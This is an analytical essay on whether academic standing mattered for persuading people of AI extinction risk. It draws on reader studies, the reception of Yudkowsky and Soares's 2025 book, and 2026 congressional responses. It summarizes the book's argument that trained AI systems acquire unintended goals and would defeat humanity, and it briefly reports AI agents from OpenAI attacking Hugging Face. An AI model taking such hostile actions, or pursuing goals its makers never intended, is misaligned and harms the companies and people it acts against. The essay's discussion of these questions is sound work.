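In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed eight introductions to AI safety to researchers who had published at three leading machine learning conferences. About 28 people rated each one. The participants preferred technical pieces written for people like them. Their favorite overall was a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who works in machine learning. Their least favorite was a talk based on Joe Carlsmith's philosophical report about power-seeking AI, even though effective altruists tend to admire it. In their comments, many asked to hear from AI researchers and complained about philosophy and speculation.

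This looks like an effect of the authors' standing, but the texts differed too. In the comments on *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, one reader proposed testing this by swapping the authors' names. Gates replied that they probably lacked the time, money and access to researchers to do so, but considered the importance of status "pretty true" anyway. But Gates's own talk came second, even though Gates was not an AI researcher. Other commenters pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention existential risk, so researchers could like them without becoming any more worried.

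Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly assigned 111 respondents, mostly academics who worked on machine learning, to read one of four texts and measured how their beliefs changed. The texts were an essay by Stuart Russell, a warning about technology by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a WIRED article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction. Views on AI risk hardly changed, and Field found no significant difference between the texts. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the study was probably too small to detect a moderate effect.

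Readers in Field's survey found Russell's essay the most convincing of the four, and Field reports that texts backed by an expert did slightly better. Gates and Burns had used an essay by Russell with nearly the same title, and it ranked fifth of eight, so Russell's high rating in Field's survey may be partly because the other texts were weaker.

About 63 per cent of the experts who answered Field's survey had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The idea is one of the two central theses about machine goals in *Superintelligence*, which had come out roughly ten years earlier.

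A study of a talk by a MIRI speaker had a stronger result but a weaker design. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the average estimated chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. It rose by 12 percentage points among people who had heard little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

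The study had no control group, the audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author. The study doesn't show what MIRI can do without a university's help, because the setting was a Harvard science lecture and a Harvard physicist led the discussion. It suggests that newcomers are easier to persuade than experts, which is relevant to 2014, when far more people were newcomers.

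Other recent tests have varied the message instead. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk communication for public mobilization* tested different themes on 1,063 people. Existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and warnings about jobs and children did best. Bostrom's book on existential risk sold well, but it needed only a small share of the public as buyers, and a campaign to mobilise voters needs many more people.

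Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a polling firm's report on focus groups, found to the researchers' surprise that participants considered catastrophic risk plausible only after hearing about a real case of harm. The case was an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that OpenAI's own agents had carried out that July. The firm also changed its script to admit that the danger sounds like science fiction, so the incident may not fully explain the participants' response. Bostrom had no such incident to cite in 2014, so his readers had to rely more on his argument and on their opinion of him.

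## The Berkeley institute's own book in 2025

Unlike the works published between 2008 and 2014, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is a full-length book by MIRI's own people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine much more intelligent than people would kill everyone, and that governments must stop anyone from building it. Little, Brown, a large American trade publisher, released the book on 16 September 2025. In Britain, Bodley Head, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published it under a milder subtitle, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*.

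Neither author had a university post, and neither publisher was a university press. The book is therefore the closest thing to a test of what MIRI could do without Oxford. It doesn't show what an unknown author could do, because Yudkowsky was no longer unknown. His biography on the American publisher's page mentions no degree, but it lists a talk on TED's main stage, a place among TIME's 100 most influential people in AI, and nearly 200,000 followers on X. He had gained some standing since 2011, though from press attention rather than a university.

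### How the argument changed

Readers of Bostrom would recognize about half of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares's first chapter, "Humanity's special power", concerns the same advantage in intelligence that Bostrom described in his preface. They also repeat the older claims about machines' goals and conclude that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligent machine.

The new material is in the chapters titled "Grown, not crafted", "Learning to want" and "You don't get what you train for". It concerns how companies make present AI systems, and it runs roughly as follows:

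1. Engineers don't write a modern AI system's behaviour line by line. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure changes the numbers until the system's output scores well. The engineers understand the procedure, but they can't read the finished numbers.
2. A system that pursues goals persistently does better on many hard tasks. Training therefore favours such systems, even if nobody set out to build a machine with goals.
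3. The score measures behaviour. Many different goals would lead to the same good behaviour during training, so developers can't choose which of them they get.
4. Once the system is powerful enough to have options it lacked in training, its goals may lead it to do things its makers never wanted.

A system trained to please its users might end up with the goal of helping people, getting their approval, or producing some pattern of words that usually came with approval. All three goals would score equally well until the system could produce the pattern without people.

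Bostrom's paperclip machine does what its makers told it to do, but according to the 2025 book, even a perfect instruction would not help, because nobody knows how to make a trained system adopt it. Yudkowsky made a similar point in 2008 with his story about the tanks. It was unclear then whether the way of building AI he was warning about would prevail, but by 2025 every leading company was using it.

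The second step is also a reply to people who, like Drexler, doubt that useful systems would have goals of the dangerous kind. It is probably the weakest step. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss the question of whether Stockfish, a chess program, "wants" to win as a matter of definition. Its author thinks the answer affects what we should predict, and that much of the book makes sense only if machines come to have real intentions. That seems too strong, because Stockfish beats people whether or not it wants anything. But Stockfish also never tries to do anything outside the game. It is an open question whether training on many tasks produces a system that pursues goals beyond all of them, and defining "want" would not answer it.

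Yudkowsky and Soares are also close to certain of their conclusions and want a worldwide halt, whereas Bostrom hedged and asked for research. Albergotti (2025), in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*, notes that they don't offer slower development as an option and want even Safe Superintelligence, a company founded to build superintelligence safely, to shut down. A reader who accepted Bostrom's book and rejected theirs might therefore have been responding to their stronger claims and demands rather than to their lack of a professorship.

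MIRI was blunt on purpose. *Book review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a dispute between MIRI and more moderate advocates, who think caution keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of carefully managed messages and might act if somebody stated the case plainly. Publishing the book also tested that belief, so MIRI's lack of academic credentials was only one of several differences from 2014.

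### Sales, endorsements and reviews

The book entered the New York Times bestseller lists at number 7 for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a LessWrong discussion. One participant noted that it had few Amazon reviews and asked what the ranking meant. The ranking is less informative than a sales figure because the lists compare books over a single week. It doesn't show whether this book will approach the 250,000 copies that Oxford reported for *Superintelligence* after six years, but MIRI's authors did reach the same lists as Bostrom.

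The publisher's page for Yudkowsky and Soares's book quotes 33 named people praising it. Ten have university titles, including Yoshua Bengio, the Harvard geneticist George Church and the Cambridge historian Christopher Clark. Five had held national security posts in the US government. Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate and former chairman of the Federal Reserve, recommended it, and so did the actor Mark Ruffalo and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The book had the kind of impressive endorsements that Karnofsky had criticized SIAI for lacking in 2012.

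Several of these people endorsed reading the book more than they endorsed its conclusion. Bengio called its scenario thought-provoking. John Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, said he doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction. None of the 33 was a serving government official or the head of a leading AI company. But more scientists were willing to lend their names than MIRI's supporters expected. *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes its poster's earlier belief that many people privately found the danger credible but far fewer would say so in public, least of all by endorsing a book with that title. One reader argued in the comments that strong endorsements are unusually useful for such a book because people wonder how seriously to take it. Bostrom's Oxford professorship may have helped people take him seriously in the same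 way.

Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who had founded a research centre with Tallinn, counted the authors' position in their favour. He wrote that people often dismiss warnings about AI as advertising by AI companies, but these authors are not from the industry and had been giving the same warnings since before it took its present form.

Critics who disliked the book mostly attacked its style and reasoning, not its authors' lack of degrees. Book Marks' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a digest of reviews, quotes Stephen Marche in the New York Times, who compared the book to a Scientology manual, and Adam Becker in The Atlantic, who found "flat assertions and shaky analogies" instead of evidence. The Washington Post's reviewer thought the instructions were vague and there were too many parables, but accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares were "certainly experts in their field". In the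 part of that review reprinted in Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?*, the reviewer introduces Yudkowsky as a philosopher and computer scientist, a description a newspaper would have been less likely to use in 2008.

The Spectator's *The end is nigh* was harshest about the book's geopolitics, because Yudkowsky and Soares want nuclear powers to monitor AI research and attack countries that continue it. The reviewer complains that they often admit to being outside their expertise and then make confident recommendations. This is a reasonable use of credentials. Nobody needs a degree to set out an argument that readers can check, but a prediction of how China would respond to an air strike on North Korea depends heavily on the judgement of whoever makes it. Even so, in the version printed in The Spectator Australia (2025), the reviewer starts by warning that readers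 can't safely ignore Yudkowsky, since he helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder and Sam Altman has acknowledged his influence.

Some reviewers held Yudkowsky and Soares's community against them. The Washington Post's reviewer brought up Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment from LessWrong about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it, though the book mostly avoids such ideas. The Hinternet's essayist could not forget that the warning came from the same community. Bostrom had belonged to some of the same online circles in the 1990s, but most of his readers knew him as an Oxford professor. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to have anticipated this. According to Arc, they still think a safe superintelligence would be good to have one day, but they play down their transhumanism in the book to build a broad coalition.

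Specialists were often disappointed. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible and up to date than the authors' earlier work but "significantly less coherent", with premises they don't fully explain. According to Transformer's *Book review*, it should have been a wake-up call but was a chore to read. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal site Lawfare, Kraus (2025) judged that Yudkowsky and Soares had not proved their thesis. Albergotti read the book with an open mind and remained unconvinced, partly because he saw no way to disprove it.

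The book still became the text that opponents felt they had to answer, as *Superintelligence* had been a decade earlier. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work. They explain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that they wanted to reply to their critics but could find no standard statement of their critics' case, so they chose the book by the movement's central figure.

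If Collier is right, Yudkowsky and Soares's book argued less carefully than Yudkowsky's earlier essays but reached far more people. Weak arguments are therefore unlikely to have kept those essays obscure. More likely reasons are their length, their difficulty, the lack of a publisher and bad timing.

### Two warnings in 2023

Two warnings from spring 2023 contrast argument and standing more sharply. In March, TIME published an article in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the largest training runs. He gave his reasons at length, and said that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the ban. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gave no reasons, but Hinton, Bengio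 and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it.

Within days of the publication of Yudkowsky's article, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about his prediction that everyone would die, and people in the room laughed. He spoke at TED the following month. But governments did not take up his proposal. The Listener, which mistakenly places the article in the New York Times, remarks that the call for air strikes did not endear him to AI companies.

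Politicians found the short statement much easier to use. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address that September. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, was still citing it in 2026, at his meeting with Chinese and American scientists. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*, he mentioned who had signed it and complained that the Senate had held "no serious discussion" of the danger.

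So the statement, which gave no argument, influenced officials more than Yudkowsky's warning, which gave one. But Yudkowsky also wanted governments to close down much of an industry, by force if necessary, while people could agree with the statement without changing anything they did. A fairer test would have asked the same famous people to sign Yudkowsky's demands, and many of them would surely have refused.

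The statement also depended on arguments that its readers never saw. The signatories had encountered the case for AI risk or watched the technology improve, and some of them had changed their minds. Their names then helped the conclusion reach people who would not study the reasons. Two years later, when Little, Brown was selling a book that laid out those reasons, its description began with the statement and noted that both authors had signed it. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a blogger's excitement about the book because of the statement. The blogger hoped to finally learn why so many experts were worried, and felt let down.

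Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, argues that short signed statements are easier to dismiss than long reports such as *AI 2027*, a detailed forecast with data, appendices and footnotes. Vice President J. D. Vance said he had read it. The forecast looked like scholarship, but it came from a small non-profit rather than a university. Wong may be right that such a report is harder to dismiss once somebody has opened it, but legislators who spoke publicly about extinction in 2026 mostly cited people rather than reports.

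### Whom legislators listened to

Sanders is the clearest case of a legislator who met one of the authors. Gambino reports in *'Slow this thing down'* that he travelled to California in February 2026 and met unspecified tech leaders, then called on Congress to "slow this thing down" in remarks at Stanford. On 4 March he posted a video on X in which he asked "some of the leading AI experts" whether AI would endanger humanity. One of them was Yudkowsky, who has no degree. The image at the top showed him speaking, according to a screenshot reproduced by the hostile blogger SE Gyges (2026).

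Six months later, on 3 September, Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which is close to what the book recommends. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development until a regulator had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. The bill also targets AI systems that build better versions of themselves, which is Good's idea from 1965.

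The order of events suggests that Yudkowsky influenced Sanders, but it doesn't prove it. Sanders had met other people on the same trip. He also didn't need MIRI to suggest blaming "AI oligarchs", as the announcement does, because he has attacked the power of billionaires throughout his career.

Most of Congress paid attention only after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and said that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* reports that his colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance of that happening within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Within days, dozens of legislators from both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI. In Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, Sam Silverman, a policy adviser, says that most politicians had never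 heard from a researcher before.

Yudkowsky and Soares had said much the same in a bestseller a year earlier. Coxon added no new argument about how machines get their goals, but he had worked at a leading company and had given up his job to say this. That was a good reason to pay attention, because people rarely accuse their own employer of endangering the world unless they believe it. Outsiders, including Oxford professors, can't offer that kind of evidence, however good their arguments. But Coxon also spoke less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face became public, so his position can't fully explain the attention he received.

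The witnesses that autumn had similar backgrounds. Sanders invited Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack, to a private Senate briefing on 16 September (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Two weeks later, a Senate subcommittee heard from Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027* and had endorsed the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. His printed testimony opens with his old job forecasting AI at OpenAI, not with the book (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). In November, the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari asked how many more engineers and scientists from AI companies would have to warn Congress, and Sanders cited Hinton (Common Dreams, *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*). On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency, again relying on leading experts and the technology's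 creators (Common Dreams, 2026, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*).

Standing evidently still mattered to legislators, but by 2026 the most effective kind came from an AI company or a Nobel Prize. Even that was not enough to get Sanders's bill through Congress, so he planned to reintroduce it in January 2027.

Yudkowsky's prominence could also be a handicap. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US, complains that his public behaviour damages the cause's reputation and makes her work harder. Her host, Liron Shapira, thinks she asks too much of the man who laid the movement's foundations. People with university posts can embarrass their allies too, but the allies of a well-known individual have no institution to point to instead.

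### How much the trial shows

Oxford closed FHI in April 2024, after years of disputes between the institute and the philosophy faculty, including the freeze on hiring and fundraising. The bestseller, the Senate briefings and the proposed ban all came later, so by then the ideas could spread without an institute at Oxford, though they may have depended on one earlier. FHI had already published its papers and trained its researchers, and people went on reading *Superintelligence*.

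Conditions were also far more favourable in 2025 than in 2014. Hundreds of millions of people had used AI systems that could hold a conversation, so a writer no longer had to persuade them that capable machines were possible. Hinton, who in 2015 had expected no such machines before 2070, now put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Bengio, who had once suspected that further gains in intelligence would be very hard to achieve, recommended MIRI's book. Some of the book's readers and endorsers had first encountered its claims in Bostrom's. If Oxford's name helped make the subject respectable, Yudkowsky and Soares benefited without having to use the name themselves.

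A made-up calculation shows why the 2025 book's success is only weak evidence about whether academic standing was essential in 2014. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that it was. They might give the book an 80 per cent chance of becoming a bestseller if standing was essential in 2014, because so much had changed since then, and a 95 per cent chance if it was never essential. Learning that the book succeeded would lower their probability that standing had been essential from 50 to about 46 per cent, while learning that it had failed would have raised it to 80 per cent. Failure would have been much stronger evidence because almost everything except academic standing was in the book's favour.

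The book's success shows that readers will sometimes take this argument from authors without an academic post or an academic publisher. It is weaker evidence about elites. Sanders listened to Yudkowsky, but no major funder is known to have changed course as Karnofsky did.

A better test would have been a book by Yudkowsky from a large trade publisher in the summer of 2014, but nobody can run that test now. Researchers could still send the same chapter to several hundred legislative aides, randomly describe its author as a MIRI researcher, an Oxford professor or a former employee of an AI company, and compare how many aides in each group asked for a meeting. But aides in 2026 have already heard that AI might kill everyone. To learn how people reacted to that claim in 2014, the researchers would have to use a danger that sounds as strange today as superintelligence did then.
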